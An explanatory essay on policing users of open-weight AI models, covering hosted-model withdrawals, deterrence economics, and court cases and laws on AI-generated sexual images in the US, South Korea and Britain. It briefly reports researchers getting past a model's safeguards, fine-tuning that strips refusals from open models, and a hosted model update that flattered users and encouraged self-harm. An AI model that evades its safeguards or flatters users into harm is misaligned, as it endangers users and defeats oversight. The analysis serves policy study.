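# Enforcing the law against users of AI once model weights are public

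## What changes when a model's weights are public

An AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model with ordinary software and a powerful enough computer. Most people have only used hosted models, where the provider keeps the weights on servers it controls and users send requests through an app, a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has put online for anyone to download, run and change. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most of their developers don't release the training data or training code.

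Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists several. Small companies and universities can build on a model they could not afford to train, outside researchers can examine it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But publishing also makes misuse harder to detect. A provider may notice somebody writing phishing emails with its hosted model and can close the account, whereas no company can see the same person doing it with an open-weight model on their own computer. Enforcement then has to target the people who use or hold the model, or the firms and devices around them. Any such method raises the questions of how much misuse it stops and how far it reduces privacy, restricts free expression and puts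 innocent people under suspicion.

### Two hosted models withdrawn within hours

Events in June 2026 showed how much control a host has. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. (A safeguard is anything that makes a model or service refuse, detect or report harmful use.) Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. *How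 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes it as a licence requirement on exporting the two models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it was switching both models off for every customer.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Customers didn't have to install or return anything, because the shutdown and the repair both happened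 on servers they didn't control.

A company cannot recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the order was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download under a permissive licence. If the Chinese government had told Z.ai to withdraw the model a week later, the company could have taken down its own download page, but the copies other people had already downloaded would have kept working.

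Switching off a hosted model also has limits. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. Still, withdrawing a model only removes capabilities that people cannot get elsewhere, and many of the alternatives are open-weight models.

### What the developer gives up

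A company that hosts a model can see what users ask for. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that once weights are public, developers cannot watch how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse back to its source. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes some of the most capable open-weight models. The police therefore have no provider's log to request, and the evidence is on the user's own machine or in whatever the user sent to other people.

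Account bans also stop being possible, because there are no accounts. A host can check who its customers are, limit what new ones may do and expel those who break the rules. An open-weight release reaches everyone at once, from casual users to teams with the money and skill of a developer, and Tse and colleagues point out that the publisher has no way to admit some and exclude others.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that is an open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The developer of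 an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and a person who liked the fault has reason to keep the old file.

Only some safeguards come with the weights. Filters that screen requests or answers sit outside the model, so users can leave them off. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are included, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation, testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) report that safeguards on recent open models hardly hindered them.

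The most durable defence so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. In an earlier update in *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that the method seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It may therefore be least effective against the more common kinds of abuse.

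A skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and the 2025 update identifies modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The person who altered a model and the person who commits a crime with it may therefore be strangers in different countries, which matters when a prosecutor decides whom to charge.

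### Irreversible, but not equally easy to find

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a model once its weights are public. It also says that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the model, and that removal is a "significant barrier to many casual malicious users". Motivated people can still find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. The report does not quantify the barrier, so it is unknown how many would-be abusers give up when the obvious download link disappears. But if much misuse is opportunistic, removal could prevent a lot of it even if it stops only casual users.

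Hardware is also a barrier, though a temporary one. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the danger they pose comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The research organisation Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier (listed in its *Open-weight models*). Capabilities that need a data centre this year may therefore be available on a desktop computer next year.

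Open models now trail the best hosted ones by a matter of months. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on 3 December 2026 as 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. In cybersecurity, where misuse is a particular worry, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of 6 to 7 months on a different measure. The gap is wider on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 did not refuse the work and did better than GLM-5.2, but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

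AISI treats the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. If open developers keep up their pace, the lag is also roughly how long restrictions on a hosted model can keep an ability out of general circulation. Legislation and criminal trials rarely move that fast.

### Who is left to hold responsible

A government can put pressure on any person or firm in the chain between a model's training and a crime committed with it.

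Before a model's weights are released, authorities can ask the developer for tests, cleaner training data and a slower rollout. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners and publishing the weights only after the evaluations were complete. After release, the developer can do little to help, and it may be in a country that does not cooperate.

Distributors such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope can take files down and, if the law requires it, ask who is downloading them. Tse and colleagues regard distributors as one of the main remaining points of control, but concede that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy.

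Cloud companies rent out the machines that the largest models need, and they know their customers, at least by payment details. Chip suppliers could in principle build processors that report what they are running, a technique called attestation. Makers of phones, computers and printers can restrict what owners do with their devices. The last party is the end user, the person or organisation that runs the model for its own purposes.

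Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes, and Tse and colleagues leave how to divide responsibility as an open question. Casper and colleagues add that this is complicated in practice because open models often pass through many people, in several jurisdictions, before they reach the person who does the damage. In the United States, the debate has extended to proposals to stop people from downloading Chinese models.

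Whoever the target is, the law can intervene at three points. It can punish a harmful act after it happens, as when a court convicts someone of fraud and treats the software only as evidence. This leaves lawful users alone, but someone has already been harmed. The law can also punish possession of the tool, whether or not the holder has harmed anyone, as many countries do with burglary equipment. Police can then act earlier, but they must find out what people keep on their own computers, and legislators must define the forbidden file in words that do not also cover a researcher's or an artist's copy. Finally, the law can require devices or services to be designed so that they will not carry out the act. No one then has to catch an offender, but the restriction applies to every owner, nearly all of them innocent, and when it blocks a lawful use by mistake, there may be nobody to appeal to.

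### Deterrence in numbers

Punishing acts or possession reduces misuse mainly through deterrence, the offending that people forgo because they fear being caught. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form a person holds back when

p × S > G

where p is the chance of punishment, S its severity and G the gain from the crime, all in the same unit, usually money.

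Suppose a person expects to make $5,000 from a scam written with a language model. Victims report 20% of such scams, the police trace the culprit in 20% of reported cases, and half of those cases end in conviction. The chance of punishment is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2%. If the offender would pay $100,000 to avoid the sentence, the expected punishment is 2% of that, or $2,000. This is less than the expected gain, so the person goes ahead with the scam. To stop it by severity alone, a legislature would have to make the sentence so harsh that the offender would pay more than $250,000 to avoid it.

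If the scammer instead uses a hosted model, whose provider keeps account records, the police might be able to trace 60% of reported cases. The chance of punishment would then rise to 6% and the expected punishment to $6,000, so the same sentence would be enough to deter the scammer. In this invented example, publishing the weights weakens deterrence by making the scammer harder to trace, while the sentence stays the same. How much harder depends on the crime, since the police can also trace people through bank transfers, phone numbers and seized computers.

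Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters crime considerably more than the severity of the punishment. This contradicts Becker's model, in which doubling either has the same effect. Studies tend to find less crime when police are added or patrols are concentrated where crime is frequent, while lengthening sentences that are already long adds little deterrence. Nagin's finding concerns only the risk of being caught, and the evidence that a higher chance of prison after conviction deters crime is much weaker. The risk of being caught also deters only offenders who are aware of it.

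Longer sentences may add little deterrence partly because the extra years are so far off. The second ten years of a twenty-year sentence begin a decade from now. To somebody who discounts the future at 10% a year, twenty years feels only about 39% worse than ten, and many offenders probably discount more steeply. Most of the research on deterrence covers offences such as burglary and robbery, so applying it to crimes committed on a computer is an inference. If it does apply, heavier sentences are a poor substitute for the provider's records that are lost when weights are published.

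### Penalties after the harm, rules before it

Sometimes no penalty is enough to deter people from causing harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained when this happens in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it. Lawsuits make people careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. This fails when the harm exceeds what the person can pay, or when the person may never be sued. Suppose someone with $50,000 in savings could do $10 million of damage and would face a successful claim one time in five. Their expected bill if the damage occurs is $10,000, a thousandth of the harm, and their incentive to take care shrinks accordingly.

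Two other considerations in Shavell's analysis favour penalising harm after it happens over making rules in advance. People usually know more about their own activities than a regulator does, and a system of penalties incurs most of its costs only when something has gone wrong, while a rule burdens everyone it covers. Both matter a lot for software that most people use lawfully. Criminal law strengthens this case somewhat, because a person without money can still go to prison. But prison sentences also have an upper limit, and they do nothing about offenders who are never found.

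Penalties imposed after the harm work best against fraud. Victims usually discover that their money is gone, the payment leaves a record, and the loss from a single scam is limited. Courts can order repayment, but often both the money and the person who took it have left the country. Detection is the weak point of this approach. Where preventive rules are needed, banks and payment companies can apply them to suspicious transfers, so no one has to inspect people's computers for models.

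Abusive images are a harder case. No payment can make up for the harm to a person whose face or body appears in them. Offenders who share the images leave a trail, but if they keep them private, the person depicted may never find out and complain. Shavell's second condition is therefore a good argument for intervening earlier against private making, such as through a possession offence or a check built into the device, although these measures also intrude the most on private life.

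With mass-casualty misuse, such as a biological attack, both conditions fail completely. No individual could pay for the harm. An attacker who expects to die, or who does not mind prison, may not be deterred even by certain capture, because the attack matters more to them than any sentence. Rules that apply before the harm are then the only kind that can work. Some have to apply before publication, when the developer can still clean the training data or decide to keep the weights private. Others can govern the physical steps that an attacker must still carry out after downloading a model. Bengio and colleagues list screening orders for synthetic DNA, and checking the customers who place them, among the defences against biological attack. Shavell's point about knowledge is a problem for such rules, since a regulator has to judge in advance which abilities are dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues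 warn that new capabilities can be unpredictable.

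## Prosecutions for sexual images made with AI models

In May 2024 a federal grand jury in Wisconsin indicted Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, over obscene images of children who did not exist. He had allegedly made the images on his own laptop with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns written descriptions into pictures. In *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, the Stanford policy researcher Pfefferkorn (2025) expected this to be the first criminal case on generative AI, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and the First Amendment to reach a federal appeals court. In August 2026, before any jury had heard the charges, the appeals court held that the government could not prosecute Anderegg for keeping the images at home. The government can still prosecute him for making and sending them.

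### A report from Instagram

The appeals court's opinion, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), gives the government's account of how the police found Anderegg. In October 2023 Instagram's owner, Meta, reported a user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes such reports to the police. The user had apparently sent AI-generated images to a minor's account and explained in the messages that he made them with Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant, and searched his home, laptop and phones. The recipient was a 15-year-old boy, according to the Justice Department's 2024 announcement of the case, *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*.

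Anderegg ran the model on his own machine, where nobody was monitoring it. Meta could report him only because he put the images on its service. American law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse material once they know about it, but not to search for it. If Anderegg had kept the images to himself, the police would probably have had no grounds for a warrant.

The method that caught Anderegg is unlikely to catch a person who shares nothing, though police sometimes find private images in other ways, such as when they seize a computer in a different investigation or when someone in the household complains. In Gary Becker's model, that person's chance of punishment is close to zero. Suppose the police catch one private maker in 1,000, and that the person serves five years, the minimum Anderegg would face if convicted on all four original counts. The expected punishment is then about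 two days in prison. If sharing the images raises the chance to one in ten, it rises to six months. These odds are invented, but they show why a severe sentence (the maximum in this case was 70 years) may do little to deter people who keep their images private.

Even people who do share such images may escape attention, because investigators have so many reports to deal with. NCMEC received roughly 36.2 million in 2023, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General. Most had nothing to do with AI. WPR's *People using AI to create child porn is a growing problem* reports that Wisconsin's attorney general, Josh Kaul, expects AI to make the backlog much worse, because one person can quickly generate many images for investigators to track down. Platforms also find much known material by matching it against lists of earlier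 images, which don't include newly generated pictures.

### The Supreme Court's earlier rulings

The full opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces along with a concurrence, depends mainly on three Supreme Court decisions on the First Amendment. The amendment protects free speech, with exceptions that include obscenity. Under a test from 1973, a work is obscene if it meets all three of these conditions: an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

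In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. It accepted that states could regulate the trade in obscenity, but held that they could not dictate what a person reads or watches alone at home. The justices rejected Georgia's argument that it was protecting the man's mind from the effects of the films.

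*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) limited that right. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Osborne's home, and this time the Court let a state punish possession. The justices reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect the children in such photographs by destroying the market for them, not to improve Osborne's thoughts. The pictures were also a permanent record of abuse, and there was evidence that offenders used them to persuade other children to take part. The Court had already decided in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, whether or not they are obscene.

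In 1996 Congress addressed computer-generated images by banning any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if no child was involved in making it. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Its earlier cases had rested on harm to the children in the pictures, but this ban covered images made without children, including images that were not obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers only obscene depictions of minors but expressly applies even if the minor does not exist. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under that law.

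| Material kept at home | May the government punish possession? |
|---|---|
| Obscene film of adults | No (*Stanley*) |
| Sexual images of real children | Yes (*Osborne*) |
| Computer-made images of imaginary children, not obscene | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) |
| Computer-made images of imaginary children, obscene | No, according to the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) |

### Why the possession charge fell

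The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, had to decide whether the last row of the table was closer to *Stanley* or to *Osborne*. The government conceded that the charged images did not depict an actual child and that it could not link them to one. At the hearing, it also conceded that its possession charge relied only on what Anderegg had in his home.

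The government nevertheless argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the case involved interstate commerce. Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Both facts help give Congress power over the conduct, but the judges did not think they changed what the government was punishing. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Pfefferkorn reports that the lower court judge had warned that *Stanley* would be "a dead letter" if a link to interstate commerce were enough to avoid it. Nearly everyone who runs an open-weight model has downloaded it. On the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, that download does not remove the home's protection from images the user later keeps there.

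The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. The judges answered that the 1969 decision depended on where the films were, not on what they showed. The government gave several reasons why protecting children was important enough to override the right recognized in *Stanley*, as it had been in *Osborne*. The court found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of those reasons in 2002.

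One argument for the possession charge was that abusers show sexual images to children to draw them into sexual activity, which the judges accepted is well known. But the Supreme Court had held that the government may not ban speech because it makes a crime more likely at some indefinite time. The facts of this case also weaken the argument. If Anderegg sent images to a boy, the charges of distributing them and of transferring them to a minor already cover that. A possession offence would let the police act before anyone sends anything, but they would first need to know about the images, and here they learned of them because he sent them.

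The government also argued that such images make sex with children seem normal to viewers. The court looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. That figure describes people whom courts had already sentenced, and it does not show that the images caused the conduct. The commission's 2012 report concluded that most research did not find that viewing such material causes people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. In 2002 the Supreme Court had left room for the government to prove a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the Seventh Circuit judges complained that the government had mostly repeated its old arguments. Better evidence might therefore produce a different result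 in a later case.

The government also hoped that banning virtual images would shrink the market for real ones. In 2002 the justices had found this implausible, because if the two were interchangeable, few people would risk prison by abusing a child when a computer could make the picture. That reasoning assumes the computer does not need real pictures, which may be less true of AI image models. Researchers have found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train them. Judge Lee raised this in his concurrence, although the government had not, and suggested that demand for AI images might increase demand for real material on which models can train. The child-protection group PACT similarly argues in *Federal Appeals Court Holds That Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that these images are not "created in a vacuum".

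The objection is strong when someone fine-tunes a model on photographs of abuse, though possessing those photographs is already a crime. The objection is weaker when someone downloads a general-purpose model, because the developer collected the training images earlier and the user may not know that they included such photographs. The better remedy in that case is probably to remove the photographs from the training data before the model is released.

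The government's best argument was that investigators can no longer tell AI images from photographs. If they cannot, a person with pictures of real abuse can claim that a computer made them, and police may spend weeks searching for a child who does not exist instead of helping a real one. Two justices, Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas, foresaw this problem in 2002. Thomas thought that if technology made it impossible to enforce the law on real images, the government might have a compelling reason to ban some lawful images. The majority disagreed, holding that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. In 2026, the Seventh Circuit admitted to "some misgivings" about following that rule but held that a lower court had no choice.

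In 2003 Congress let prosecutors make their case by showing that an image was virtually indistinguishable from one of a real minor, and gave the defendant an absolute defence if no real minor was used. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), from a different case, quotes the Senate report that explains the scheme. Someone who made an image with AI might have files to prove it, but someone who only received the image might not. The scheme therefore helps prosecutors but risks convicting people who hold lawful pictures and cannot show where they came from.

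### Making and sending remain crimes

The decision covers only the possession charge, which was the only one the government appealed. The trial judge had refused to dismiss the other three. Pfefferkorn explains that the judge let the production charge stand because *Stanley* was about possession, and the Supreme Court had not extended it to making obscene material in the 55 years since. Under the trial court's ruling, a person who generates such images at home with a local model and never shows them to anyone can still be prosecuted for producing them. The Seventh Circuit has not decided that question.

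People may therefore have a right to keep an image that it was a crime to make. But the August decision protects fewer people than it seems to, because prosecutors who find a private collection of AI images and the model on the same computer can charge the owner with production instead of possession, which carries a heavier sentence. The possession charge matters more when prosecutors cannot prove where the images came from.

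The ruling also does not cover many of the cases prosecutors bring. Most of the federal AI cases that Pfefferkorn had seen by March 2025 involved altered pictures of real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court noted that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children" and did not rule on them. A user who alters a classmate's photograph cannot safely rely on *Anderegg*, even if the user never shares the result.

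The ruling therefore seems to weaken child protection only slightly at present. Without a report or a complaint, police rarely have a way to find images kept entirely private, and when they do find them, the production charge is usually available. The privacy interest is substantial, because police can only enforce a possession offence by searching homes and personal computers. That balance would change if prosecutors began losing cases about real children to defendants who claimed their pictures were synthetic. Lee's concurrence cites experts who warn of this, but it cites no prosecution that has failed for that reason.

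In a concurrence joined by Judge Kolar, Judge Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. The judges noted that AI images now look almost exactly like photographs and place a growing burden on investigators, but said the record in *Anderegg* was too thin to settle such questions. In November, the free-speech scholar Calvert (2026) agreed in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

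### Seaton and the charge of receipt

Ten months before *Anderegg*, a different appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had upheld a conviction over images that involved no child and no AI. On Eddie Seaton's computer in Arkansas, police had found three anime drawings of boys with an adult woman. A jury convicted him of receiving obscene images of child sexual abuse, under section 1466A, and of possessing images of real children, which examiners recovered from deleted files. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children". It reasoned that *Free Speech Coalition* did not help Seaton because the law in that case had not required the images to be obscene.

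The two decisions are formally compatible, because *Anderegg* is about possession, and the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that a right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to import it or have somebody else supply it. But the combined result is strange. Downloading an obscene drawing can be a federal crime, while in three states the government may not punish the same person for keeping it on a hard drive. Someone who generates the picture locally has not received it from anyone, so prosecutors would have to charge production.

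The Eighth Circuit judges did not discuss *Stanley*. They relied on their court's 2019 decision in *United States v. Buie*, which rejected a challenge to the same possession provision that failed in *Anderegg*. But the challenge in *Buie* was to the law as a whole, and Anderegg challenged only its application to him, so the courts disagree less directly than it first appears. *Seaton* is also unpublished, so later Eighth Circuit panels do not have to follow it.

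Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to take the case in March 2026. They argue that a cartoon character has no real age, and that because obscenity depends on a jury's judgment, artists and retailers cannot know in advance which drawings will lead to prosecution. But they accept that the government may have an interest in prosecuting people over photorealistic AI images. The government waived its right to respond unless the Court asked it to (Sauer, 2026, *Waiver*).

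The case also shows how an investigation can cast suspicion on more than one person. By the lawyers' account, investigators in North Dakota downloaded abuse images over a file-sharing network from an internet address, which led police to Seaton's house. A friend living in a truck in the driveway was using the same wireless connection and was later convicted of his own offences. The images of real children on Seaton's computer were in deleted space that he could not open without extra software, and examiners could not tell when they had arrived. The friend testified that he had never used the computer, and Seaton admitted using search terms that appeared to match some of the images. After a forensic search and a four-day trial, the evidence persuaded the jury, and later the appeals court, that Seaton had knowingly possessed the images. He received 84 months in prison.

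### The Take It Down Act

Obscenity law is a poor fit for the more common case in which somebody makes a fake nude picture of a real adult. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers that case. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a "digital forgery", a computer-made image that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

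The Act makes it an offence to publish a forgery, but not to make one and keep it. Exempting private making avoids the constitutional problem in *Anderegg* and leaves private computers alone. Publication also leaves a trail, so the chance of punishment is much higher than for private making. The weakness is that the Act applies only once the picture is in circulation, when other people may have copied it.

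To limit that damage, the Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. Civil-liberties groups objected that platforms facing such a short deadline will take down lawful pictures without checking, and that the Act does not require platforms to hear from the person who posted them. The criminal offence is fairly narrow, but the removal duty also affects people who have committed no crime.

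### South Korea's ban on possession and viewing

In August 2024 journalists and students in South Korea exposed groups on the messaging service Telegram whose members swapped sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and relatives. The following month the National Assembly made it a crime to knowingly possess, buy, store or watch a sexual deepfake, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000 at the time). It also raised the maximum sentence for making one from five years to seven and removed the requirement to prove that the maker intended to distribute it.

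A law like this has a justification that was missing in *Anderegg*: the pictures show real people who did not agree to them. Viewers in a Telegram group also encourage the person who posts, much as the Supreme Court thought buyers encouraged producers in *Osborne*. But a ban on watching intrudes more on private life than either American law does, and someone who opens a link without knowing what it leads to may have to convince the police that they didn't know.

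South Korean police counted 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. They identified 120 suspects in 2023, of whom 91 (76%) were teenagers, and 682 in 2024, of whom 548 (80%) were teenagers. In the twelve months from November 2024, nearly all of which fell after the new law took effect, police counted about 1,550 cases, and about 62% of the suspects were teenagers.

These figures do not show whether the law reduced offending. The law was in force for less than three months of 2024, so it cannot explain most of that year's increase. The Telegram scandal made victims more willing to come forward, and the police started a special crackdown in late August. Both would raise the number of recorded cases even if the number of new deepfakes were falling. The law also made it a crime to view such images, which adds to the later count. A regular survey asking students whether anyone had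 made such images of them would be a better test, because the answers would not depend on how hard the police were looking.

The lower teenage share is only slightly more encouraging. Warnings in schools may have persuaded some students to stop, but police may instead have found more adults, and the number of teenage suspects rose even as their share fell. Longer sentences are unlikely to affect the youngest offenders. In 2024, 104 of the suspects were under 14, the age at which criminal responsibility begins in South Korea, so courts could not have imprisoned them under the old law or the new one.

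## Britain's offence of possessing an AI image generator

South Korea's 2024 law punishes people for possessing a sexual deepfake. In April 2026 the British Parliament made it an offence to possess software for generating child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies such a tool, whether or not anybody has used the tool. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

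The offence was still not in force in late August 2026, and no start date or charge has been publicly reported since. Any judgment about section 72 therefore has to rest on its wording. The Act lets the government choose the start date. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions, which their own authorities must bring into force.

### Prosecuting users for the images

AI-made child abuse images were already illegal in Britain. It is a crime to make, share or possess a "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. Crown Prosecution Service guidance describes a separate offence of possessing pornographic drawings, cartoons and computer-generated images of children that are grossly offensive or obscene. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains that Britain has no real counterpart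 to the constitutional right that defeated the possession charge in *Anderegg*.

In October 2024 a judge in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson, aged 27, to 18 years in prison. Nelson had used Daz 3D, a commercial program for designing 3D characters, to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. Customers sent him the photographs and paid for the results. The police caught him after he offered his services to an undercover officer in a chatroom. He had also encouraged other people to rape children, so his sentence is a poor guide to what courts give for images alone. Earlier that year a man in Dorset who admitted making indecent images received a community order and a £200 fine. The court also banned him from using AI image tools for five years without police permission.

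None of this covered the models. After the Nelson case, an article from the University of Portsmouth pointed out that software companies could still lawfully train an algorithm to produce child deepfakes. The Home Office's factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that offenders fine-tune ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

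The buyer of such a model may have no illegal images, unlike the person who trained it. Prosecutors could perhaps have charged the seller with assisting a crime, but they had no obvious charge for a buyer who had not yet generated anything.

### What prosecutors must prove

English law has long punished people for possessing tools meant for crime. Under the Theft Act 1968, somebody who carries a crowbar away from home for use in a burglary can go to prison for up to three years. The Fraud Act 2006 applies the same idea to articles for use in fraud, including computer programs. Under both laws, prosecutors must prove that the holder meant the article to be used for crime. Section 72 depends on why somebody made or altered the tool, regardless of what the present holder plans to do with it.

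The section applies to a "thing", which includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. A file of model weights clearly qualifies. A small add-on file that changes the images a larger model produces would also qualify, and perhaps so would a saved list of written instructions for the model.

The thing must also be "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" abuse images. This requirement separates specialised models from general ones. Stable Diffusion can produce illegal pictures, but its developers did not make it for that purpose, so an ordinary copy is lawful. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the section contains no exemption for them. They are protected only if a court agrees that they did not make or adapt the model for abuse images.

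In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the relevant images include obscene drawings and cartoons as well as realistic pictures. The Scottish version of the offence covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs. Oddly, the maximum prison sentence in England would therefore be longer for possessing a model for drawing an illegal cartoon (five years) than for possessing the cartoon itself (three years).

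If prosecutors prove that someone possessed such a tool, that person can still avoid conviction by proving one of several defences. One applies to people who received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another applies to people who did not know what the file was and had no reason to suspect. There are also defences for work on preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator, Ofcom.

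The word "prove" puts the burden on the accused, normally on the balance of probabilities. If a jury thinks it just as likely as not that a man didn't know what was in a downloaded file, it should convict him on an ordinary reading of the section. By contrast, people accused under the same Act of discouraging others from reporting child abuse need only produce enough evidence to raise their defence, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Judges may eventually read section 72 the same way, since the House of Lords did so with a drugs law in 2001 to protect the presumption of innocence, but no court has considered it yet.

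Internet providers have more protection. A company that only carries data commits no offence. Nor does a host such as Hugging Face, if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. The section does not require hosts to search for such files. But a host that leaves a file up after even one credible report risks prosecution, and directors who consent to the offence are personally liable. The offence also applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad.

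### Three invented holders

Suppose Amira has an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion on her laptop. She commits no offence under section 72, even if she plans to make abuse images with it. The older laws would apply once she made one or tried to. If Parliament had copied the Fraud Act, prosecutors could charge her earlier, but they would have to prove what she intended.

Someone who buys a model that the seller advertised as trained on abuse images is guilty even if they bought it out of curiosity and never opened it. They could argue that they didn't know what it was, but the advertisement gave them good reason to suspect.

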